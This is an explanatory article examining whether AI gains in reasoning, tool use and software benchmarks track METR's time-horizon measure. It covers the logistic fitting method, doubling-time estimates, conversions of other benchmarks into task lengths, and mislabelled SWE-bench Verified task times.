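# Do gains in reasoning, tool use and software benchmarks follow the same trend as the length of tasks AI can complete?

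## What is being compared, and what sharing a trend can mean

Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and usually report the percentage of tasks a model solves. In March 2025 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed instead measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. On METR's tasks, most of which come from software work, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

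The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors who search METR's chart of this result for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers cannot support the conclusions people draw from the chart. Part of the dispute depends on whether reasoning, tool use and software-engineering scores have grown in the same way. If so, the curve may be a sign of general progress rather than a fact about one kind of task.

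### The four measures

The task-length measure comes from METR. One sample task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules only from example files. Human professionals need 56 minutes for it.

Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps of inference that a model can chain correctly. For example, suppose a is 7, b is a plus 5, c is twice b, and d is c minus 9. Finding that d is 15 takes three steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before. A model may carry out such steps internally or write them out before it answers (written reasoning, or chain of thought), and its depth can differ greatly between the two.

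Tool use means calling programs, interfaces, browsers or a desktop to complete a task. One of the easier tasks is looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. A model can use tools only inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

The usual software-engineering score comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from open-source projects such as the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. A typical one might be a report that a plotting function crashes on an empty list. The model receives the report and the code and writes a patch, which succeeds if it passes tests the model has not seen.

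These measures overlap because METR's suite includes the Wikipedia task above and many tasks that are essentially software engineering with tools. Some agreement between task length and the other measures therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and would appear even if the underlying skills were largely unrelated.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The other 66 were single steps of software work that take 30 seconds or less. The researchers timed professionals with about five years of experience on average as they attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts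 less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times. Where a task carries a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold at human performance and counted whatever reached it as a success. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. With logarithms to base 2, it reads:

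p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length t, while h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e to the power β.

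For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.82. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the odds drop from even to 0.30, a 23% chance of success. At 15 minutes, two doublings below the horizon, the chance is 77%. An 80% chance requires odds of four to one, which the model reaches 2.3 doublings below its horizon, at about 12 minutes. Its 80% time horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

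Because slopes differ, which of two models has the longer horizon can depend on the reliability required. Suppose a second model has a shorter 50% horizon than the first, at 50 minutes, but a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is then 19 minutes, against 12 for the first model. Over time, the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace only if slopes stay constant. They seem to have done so up to 2025, as Kwa and colleagues report doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

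METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though readers often take it for the time a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

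### The series so far

In January 2026 METR re-estimated its horizons on a larger suite of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
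| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

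METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and calculating how many days the line takes to rise by one doubling. The result depends heavily on when the data start. Kwa and colleagues, using models from 2019 to early 2025, obtained 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. On the larger suite, METR obtained 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.4-fold in a year if it doubles every 207 days, sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. The choice of tasks also matters, but less. For models since 2023, the older suite gave 165 days, compared with 131 on the larger one.

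METR's January figures also predate its March 2026 correction of a mistake in regularisation, the penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to a METR note from that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time could still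 be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not check because it lacked the data.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the two shorter figures from January. The number is third-hand and deserves some caution until it can be checked against METR's own tables.

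### Why percentages flatten

A horizon can grow without limit, but a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. If a benchmark consists only of one-hour tasks and success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, four successive models with horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours would score 50%, 77%, 92% and 97%. The horizon quadruples each time, but the score rises by 27 points, then 15, then about 6, so someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress was slowing to a stop.

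A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the results cannot form a single long-term trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR tried to get around this by measuring tasks by how long they take humans, which puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale. This method still needs tasks that the best models fail. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's task suite is nearly saturated.

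### Five senses of "the same trend"

People who say that two measures follow the same trend may mean any of five things:

1. Both rise over time.
2. Both grow at the same rate on a common scale.
3. Both change pace at the same time.
4. Both rank models of the same date alike.
5. Both rise from the same cause.

The claims are easy to confuse because a chart of two rising lines seems to support all of them. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Two laboratories, A and B, each release one model a year, and testers measure each model's task length and reasoning depth.

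| Year | Task length, A | Task length, B | Reasoning depth, A | Reasoning depth, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| 3 | 160 minutes | 128 minutes | 6 steps | 9 steps |

Both measures rise over the two years, but the best task length grows sixteenfold and the best reasoning depth only 2.25-fold. Growth in task length speeds up sharply in the second year, while the best depth grows by half each year. Laboratory A leads on task length every year and B leads on depth, so the two measures always rank models from the same year in opposite order. The causes can also differ. For example, both laboratories might have built harnesses that let a model recover from failed commands, which lengthened the tasks it could complete, and separately trained larger models, which deepened their reasoning. The correlation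 between the logarithms of task length and depth across the six models is still 0.78, because both measures rise over time.

Saying that two benchmarks improve at "the same rate" assumes a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. METR's scale, for example, assumes a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced that line with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of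 the growth in those two years may have required relatively little improvement. Comparing rates across benchmarks also requires first converting them into human task length, which adds further assumptions.

Measures that change pace at the same time are better evidence of a shared trend than measures that all grow, because simultaneous changes are less likely to happen by chance. One such change may have occurred recently. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at the developer Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons, reasoning depth and computer use all sped up at that date, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, but one company's index cannot show whether they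 did.

Ranking models released at about the same time requires precise measurement. In METR's January table, o3 has a time horizon of 121 minutes and Claude Opus 4, released a month later, has one of 101 minutes, but their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The order is probably more certain than the overlap suggests because, as Kwa and colleagues note, a set of tasks that happens to be unusually hard lowers every model's horizon together. Even so, it would prove little if two benchmarks ranked models this close in different orders.

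Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better tool use. If they are right, the abilities measured by the other benchmarks contribute to task length. Their direct evidence is thin, since it comes from reading 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. Runs that failed because the model kept repeating a failed action fell from 12 to 2. Errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic went from 6 to 7, and poor planning or tool choice from 4 to 6. Because o1's failures were on harder tasks, these counts do not show that its reasoning failed to improve, but the clearest change is in how it responded to mistakes. That fits the observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.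 A model that recovered better from mistakes could complete considerably longer tasks without reasoning any more deeply.

### The argument from agreement

Forecasters who lean on one curve rarely spell out why it should speak for the others. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Task length, reasoning depth, tool use and software-engineering scores move together.
2. Measures that move together reflect one underlying capacity.
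3. If several measures reflect one capacity, any one of them can stand for the rest.
4. So a forecaster who knows the trend in one measure knows the trend in all of them.

The measures almost certainly move together if that means only that all of them have risen. But this doesn't support the claim that they reflect a single capacity, as the case of the two laboratories shows. It would be stronger evidence if, among models released at the same time, those that scored higher on one measure also scored higher on the others. Even then, the cause could be that a developer with more money and better staff can improve several unrelated skills at once.

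Even if a single capacity underlies these measures, one could still be a poor proxy for another, because the same gain in capacity may double task length many times but add only a few points on a test near its ceiling. However, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different absolute horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar pace. These findings favour using one measure as a proxy for the speed of progress on another, but not for the level reached.

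METR's November results include tasks that depend more on judgment than on a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results from one date don't show how fast models are improving, but these do show that a work-week horizon on checkable tasks is no guide to what the same models can do on these tasks.

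People already use benchmark scores to infer how long a task AI can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The ECI is a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam thinks this estimate fails for real research work inside AI companies, where he finds that models complete far shorter tasks and that the length of those tasks grows much more slowly.

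## Converting benchmark scores into task lengths

Todd's estimate converts points on an index into hours of work. Some such conversion is unavoidable because a point on one benchmark does not mean the same as a point on another. For example, if a model's 50% time horizon grows from 66 to 385 minutes while its slope stays at 0.6, its score rises from 90% to 98% on a benchmark of 5-minute tasks and from 46% to 80% on a benchmark of 80-minute tasks. The second benchmark shows more than four times as many points for the same improvement. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) adds that a higher score may come from the short, routine tasks in a benchmark while the long ones stay almost as hard.

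### METR's method

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, puts nine existing benchmarks on the scale of human task time. The researchers took benchmarks for which they could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models. They then fitted the logistic curve from METR's original paper, with a correction for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

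Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer. It is one in four for a question with four options and zero for a free-response question. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is one in a thousand.

Some benchmarks have published scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks by difficulty. LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, reports separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. For these benchmarks, METR used maximum likelihood, choosing the h and β that make the observed scores most probable. Most leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both h and β. For these, METR assumed that β was 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and found the h at which the curve's average over all the tasks equalled the reported score. Only one h fits, because a longer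 horizon always raises the predicted score.

A hypothetical benchmark shows how much the conversion depends on the assumption. It has equal shares of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks, and none can be passed by guessing. A model's score on it rises from 70% to 90%.

| Assumed β | Overall score | On 5-minute tasks | On 20-minute tasks | On 80-minute tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
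| 0.6 | 70% | 90% | 74% | 46% | 66 minutes |
| 0.6 | 90% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 385 minutes |
| 1.2 | 70% | 98% | 82% | 29% | 48 minutes |
| 1.2 | 90% | over 99% | 97% | 74% | 145 minutes |

The horizon grows by 2.5 doublings if the slope is 0.6, but by only 1.6 if it is 1.2. If the two scores were a year apart, the same results would therefore give a doubling time of 4.7 months with the first slope and 7.5 months with the second. The estimates differ because a model that scores 90% has a horizon beyond the longest task in the benchmark. The curve has to be extrapolated to the task length at which success falls to 50%, and that length is much greater if the curve is shallow. Scores by task length would show which slope is right, since a model that solves 46% of the 80-minute tasks has a different slope from one that solves 29%.

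Correcting for guessing also affects the horizon. If every question had four options, a model that scored 70% could answer only 60% of them without guessing, and at a slope of 0.6 its horizon would drop from 66 minutes to about 36.

METR tested the shortcut of setting β to 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, where the split scores also allowed a full fit. Horizons appeared to grow faster with the shortcut than in the full fit, because the real slope is much steeper than 0.6. For example, the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high overall score, a much longer horizon when the real one was only somewhat longer. The real slope can be roughly estimated from METR's notes. METR assumed that hard problems take people five times as long as easy ones, and calculated that the ratio would have to be about 40 for the slope to match the 0.6 of its own suite. A ratio of five is 2.3 doublings and a ratio of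 40 is 5.3, so the slope on LiveCodeBench must be around 0.6 × 5.3 / 2.3, or 1.4. The second slope used for the invented benchmark is therefore quite realistic.

On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. This is expected, because the assumed slope is the average slope for that suite. When METR (2026) compared ways of fitting the curve, a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model. That supports using one model's slope for another on the same tasks, but LiveCodeBench shows that a slope may not carry over to different tasks.

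The check on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder to interpret. The shortcut made growth look faster there too, which METR attributes to lower slopes among the best models. But with a lower slope, a high score corresponds to a longer horizon, so assuming a slope of 0.6 should have made growth look slower. The two methods used scores from different sources, which may explain more of the difference than the slope does.

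### What the conversion gave in 2025

The table gives the results for the leading models of the first half of 2025.

| Domain and benchmark | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR's suite) | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | Timed professionals, for most tasks |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | One researcher's memory of his interview practice |
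| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | 50 to 200 minutes or more | about 3 months | Estimates based on the exam's time limit |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | One researcher timing himself on 28 problems |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Two experts' times for each question |
| Desktop use (OSWorld) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | Lengths of human demonstrations |
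| Web use (WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | Public records of human attempts |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | 0.69 times the average time between disengagements | about 20 months | Distances, at assumed speeds |
| Questions about videos (Video-MME) | no valid estimate | no valid estimate | Length of the video |

METR concluded that its software suite was not an outlier and that no domain showed progress clearly slower than exponential. But the length of tasks AI could complete differed greatly between domains. Computer use tasks were roughly 50 times shorter than software tasks. That gap is between five and six doublings, which at four months each is about the two-year lag METR describes. Poor perception and clumsy clicking may explain part of the gap.

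The growth rates also differ more than "every 2 to 6 months" suggests. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. Some of that spread could come from the conversion itself, because a wrong slope distorts the growth rate, as in the invented benchmark. The results are therefore good evidence that task length was growing exponentially in several domains, but rather weak evidence of a common growth rate.

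METR tried to avoid extrapolation when estimating growth rates. For each domain, it fitted a piecewise linear trend to the logarithms of the time horizons of record-setting models. It then calculated the average doubling time between the dates when the trend passed the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the benchmark's task lengths. The doubling time therefore describes growth within the range the tasks cover, although many individual models' horizons lie outside that range.

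### How good the human times are

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, finds that only a small set of benchmarks directly report how long tasks take humans, and argues that the field needs more such benchmarks before METR's approach can spread. For benchmarks without these times, METR had to rely on estimates or assumptions. For SWE-bench Verified, it used annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would need. For LiveCodeBench, it assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems.

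If all the times in a benchmark are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, as with METR's own suite. Errors that grow with difficulty are more serious, and the AIME is a good example. The exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. It then divided each time by the share of people who solve the question, because if one in ten succeeds, it takes ten attempts on average to get a solution. METR put the success rate at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last, so the last question's adjusted time is about four hours.

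If a model improves from even odds of solving the first question to even odds of solving the last, its horizon grows by 2.3 doublings without the adjustment and 5.6 with it. The adjustment is reasonable, since a question that most people fail is harder than its time alone suggests. But METR did not apply it to its own suite, where people often failed for reasons that have nothing to do with models. The doubling times of three months on the AIME and four months on METR's tasks are therefore based on different definitions of task length.

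Even METR's own times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but times based on one person's practice sessions don't have this benefit.

### Self-driving

Tesla's driver-assistance software is the slowest case in the study, and METR measured it differently, using a website's collected reports of how far cars travel between disengagements, when the software stops driving and the human takes over. METR converted those distances into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half when t is k ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages an hour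 between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

On this measure, the self-driving horizon grew about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 16-fold for the AIME. Tesla owners may use the software only where they expect it to work, which would bias the figures. METR also suspects that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is far ahead of Tesla. A two-hour programming task may require ideas that no ten-minute task does, whereas a two-hour drive is mostly more of the same driving, so the self-driving horizon measures how rarely a system fails at something it can already do. It shows that exponential growth can be slow, but it is weak evidence about whether language models improve at similar rates in mathematics and software.

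### When task length measures difficulty

The conversion assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, who fitted the flexible curve to METR's results, call this predictiveness and give a test for it. Suppose model B has a much longer horizon than model A. If B is only slightly more likely than A to succeed at tasks as long as either model's horizon, the longer horizon does not reflect a large gain in capability. For example, if B's horizon is ten times as long as A's, then on tasks where A succeeds 50% of the time, B succeeds 88% of the time with a slope of 0.6 but only 57% with a slope of 0.08.

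METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had slopes below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.28.

Video-MME, which asks questions about videos of up to an hour, fell short because success depended only weakly on video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are about 1 and 45 minutes, the slope relating success to length is only about 0.15. METR calculated that the model's success rate would not drop below 50% until videos passed 1,000 minutes, far longer than any in the benchmark.

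Video length predicts success poorly even when irrelevant footage is excluded. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on CG-Bench, a video benchmark with 3,000 questions that marks the segments needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. METR's explanation is that a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. Video length is also a poor guide to human time, because a person can skip through an hour of film and answer within minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, the price of a job likewise did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

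GPQA Diamond is different because task length predicted performance there for a while. GPT-4 Turbo did noticeably worse on the questions that took experts longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly, hardly did. Once a model fails only a few questions, those failures may have nothing to do with length. Some of the official answers may be wrong, for example, a possibility that METR wanted to investigate for o3-mini. The estimated slope between task length and success then falls towards zero and the horizon becomes almost arbitrary, so converting scores to task lengths does not avoid the problem of saturation.

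Comparing growth rates requires not only predictiveness but also what Nguyen and Fithian call comparability, meaning that a tenfold increase in task length represents the same increase in difficulty everywhere. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's suite, but on LiveCodeBench it rises steeply between easy problems of about 8 minutes and hard ones of about 40. Doubling the horizon over much the same range therefore takes little improvement on METR's suite but a great deal on LiveCodeBench.

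Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with a measure of each model's ability that doesn't use the conversion into minutes. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), closer than METR's horizons were to Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons. They suggest that METR's straight-line model may be estimating general ability on its tasks rather than a length of time. If they are right, METR's chart shows real growth in ability, but the minutes are partly a label for that ability rather than a measure of task length.

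### A short doubling time from a flat curve

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied the question in ordinary office work. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and had 41 models attempt samples of them. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, which is a third of METR's cut-off. In roughly half of the job families, including law and healthcare support, the slope was not statistically significant.

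They nevertheless calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than METR's. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. Dividing that gain by 0.08 gives more than five doublings in 15 months, whereas dividing it by 0.6 would give about three quarters of one doubling and a doubling time of 20 months, the same as Tesla's. The same data can also be measured by failure rate, which takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

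Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with almost no additional automation, and they prefer to track success rates. A doubling time is therefore of little use without the slope of the curve. Workers estimated how long the tasks take, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data. The models also received all the information they needed in the prompt and had to answer in 700 words or fewer, which may have flattened the curve by removing much of what makes long tasks difficult.

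### Later conversions

METR's table is more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since, but METR still refers readers to the 2025 study for domains outside software. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) repeats the study's findings on mathematics and computer use, and adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

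Liu and colleagues avoided assuming a slope by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In their version, the chance that a model solves a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's 170 tasks, difficulty closely tracked the logarithm of the time humans took (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as many minutes. They could then estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, using only data on which models had solved them.

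Liu and colleagues applied this method to SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks: MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work in 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two of that time, counting only challenges that at least one model had solved. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to guess the times from the task descriptions, both consistently overestimated them.

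The resulting 50% horizon doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours for the best models. Because Liu and colleagues derive task lengths in minutes from METR's tasks, this confirms METR's trend less independently than they suggest. More importantly, the method gives each model a single ability across all the benchmarks, so it can produce only one trend and could not show that progress was twice as fast on one benchmark as on another. It does show that success fell much more steeply with task length on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval, so using METR's assumed slope of 0.6 would probably have misestimated growth on some of them.

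### Which benchmarks exist to convert

None of these methods can correct for the choice of benchmarks. METR considers it plausible that researchers build benchmarks in domains where progress is likely in the following months, since a test on which every model scores zero for years is of little use. This would bias METR's results towards fast growth. Similarly, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years.

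Requiring public scores for many leading models probably strengthens the bias, because developers tend to publish results where their models do well. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and METR expects all of them to be easier than real work in the same field. It notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks barely test. METR did not have good coverage of any domain with short horizons. It relied mainly on OSWorld, for which it had only overall scores and had to assume the slope.

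## Software-engineering benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified should be the easiest benchmark to convert into task length. Like most of METR's suite, it consists of software work. Annotators have estimated how long each issue takes, and published results for individual issues remove the need to assume a slope. If task length and software-engineering scores follow the same trend, this benchmark should show it.

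Kwa and colleagues made the comparison with six models released between late 2023 and the end of 2024. The annotators had sorted the issues into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues assigned each range a single time (3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes) and fitted the same logistic curve as for METR's tasks. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. At these rates, the horizon would grow about 37-fold in a year on the benchmark and sixfold on METR's tasks.

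| Model | 50% time horizon, METR's tasks | 50% time horizon, SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.8 |

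From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew 4.6-fold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The weakest models look much worse on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while o1 looks slightly better.

### Labels that are too short for easy issues

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time labels are inaccurate. If the labels were too short only for the easy issues, growth would look faster than it is. Suppose a 20-minute task is labeled as 5 minutes, while a 60-minute task is labeled correctly. A model that used to succeed half the time on the shorter task and now succeeds half the time on the longer one has tripled its horizon, but the labels would show a twelvefold increase. If the improvement took a year, the true doubling time would be 230 days, but the apparent doubling time would be 102 days.

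To check the labels, METR had contractors attempt six of the issues. Four were labeled as taking under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that the analysis assumed. The other two were labeled as taking one to four hours and took between two and three hours each, close to the assumed 120 minutes. An eightfold error for the easy issues roughly matches the table, where the two weakest models have horizons seven to eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified.

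The two groups of issues are 4.9 doublings apart by their labels (3.9 to 120 minutes) but only two doublings apart by the contractors' times (33 to 132 minutes). If the labels stretch the whole scale in that proportion, a rough correction lengthens the doubling time from 70 days to about 173, which is longer than the 143 days on METR's tasks. Six issues are far too few to establish the corrected figure, but they show that the labelling error could explain the entire difference.

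Training data may also have contributed, because the issues and their fixes are public and newer models may have seen more of them. Liu and colleagues found a six-month doubling time without using the annotators' labels, which fits the labelling explanation, although their estimate is for four benchmarks combined.

### Whose time is the yardstick

The annotators estimated the time for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's contractors started without that knowledge. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this familiarity using five recent issues, one of which they split in two, from one of METR's own code repositories. The repository's maintainers had fixed these issues as part of their normal work, and contractors then attempted four of them.

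| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 16 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 14 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 19 |
| Change a statistical resampling step | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 5.5 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often did not know the tools or techniques the project used. The contractor who attempted the resampling step wrote a patch that still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

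GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same issues, and maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, none of them added the comments in 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed less than five minutes. The models showed more knowledge of the tools than the contractors did but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

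A time horizon therefore seems to reflect how long tasks take a capable newcomer. A one-hour horizon on that scale corresponds to between 3 and 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. The maintainer's time is the better guide to what a model can take over from a company's experienced staff.

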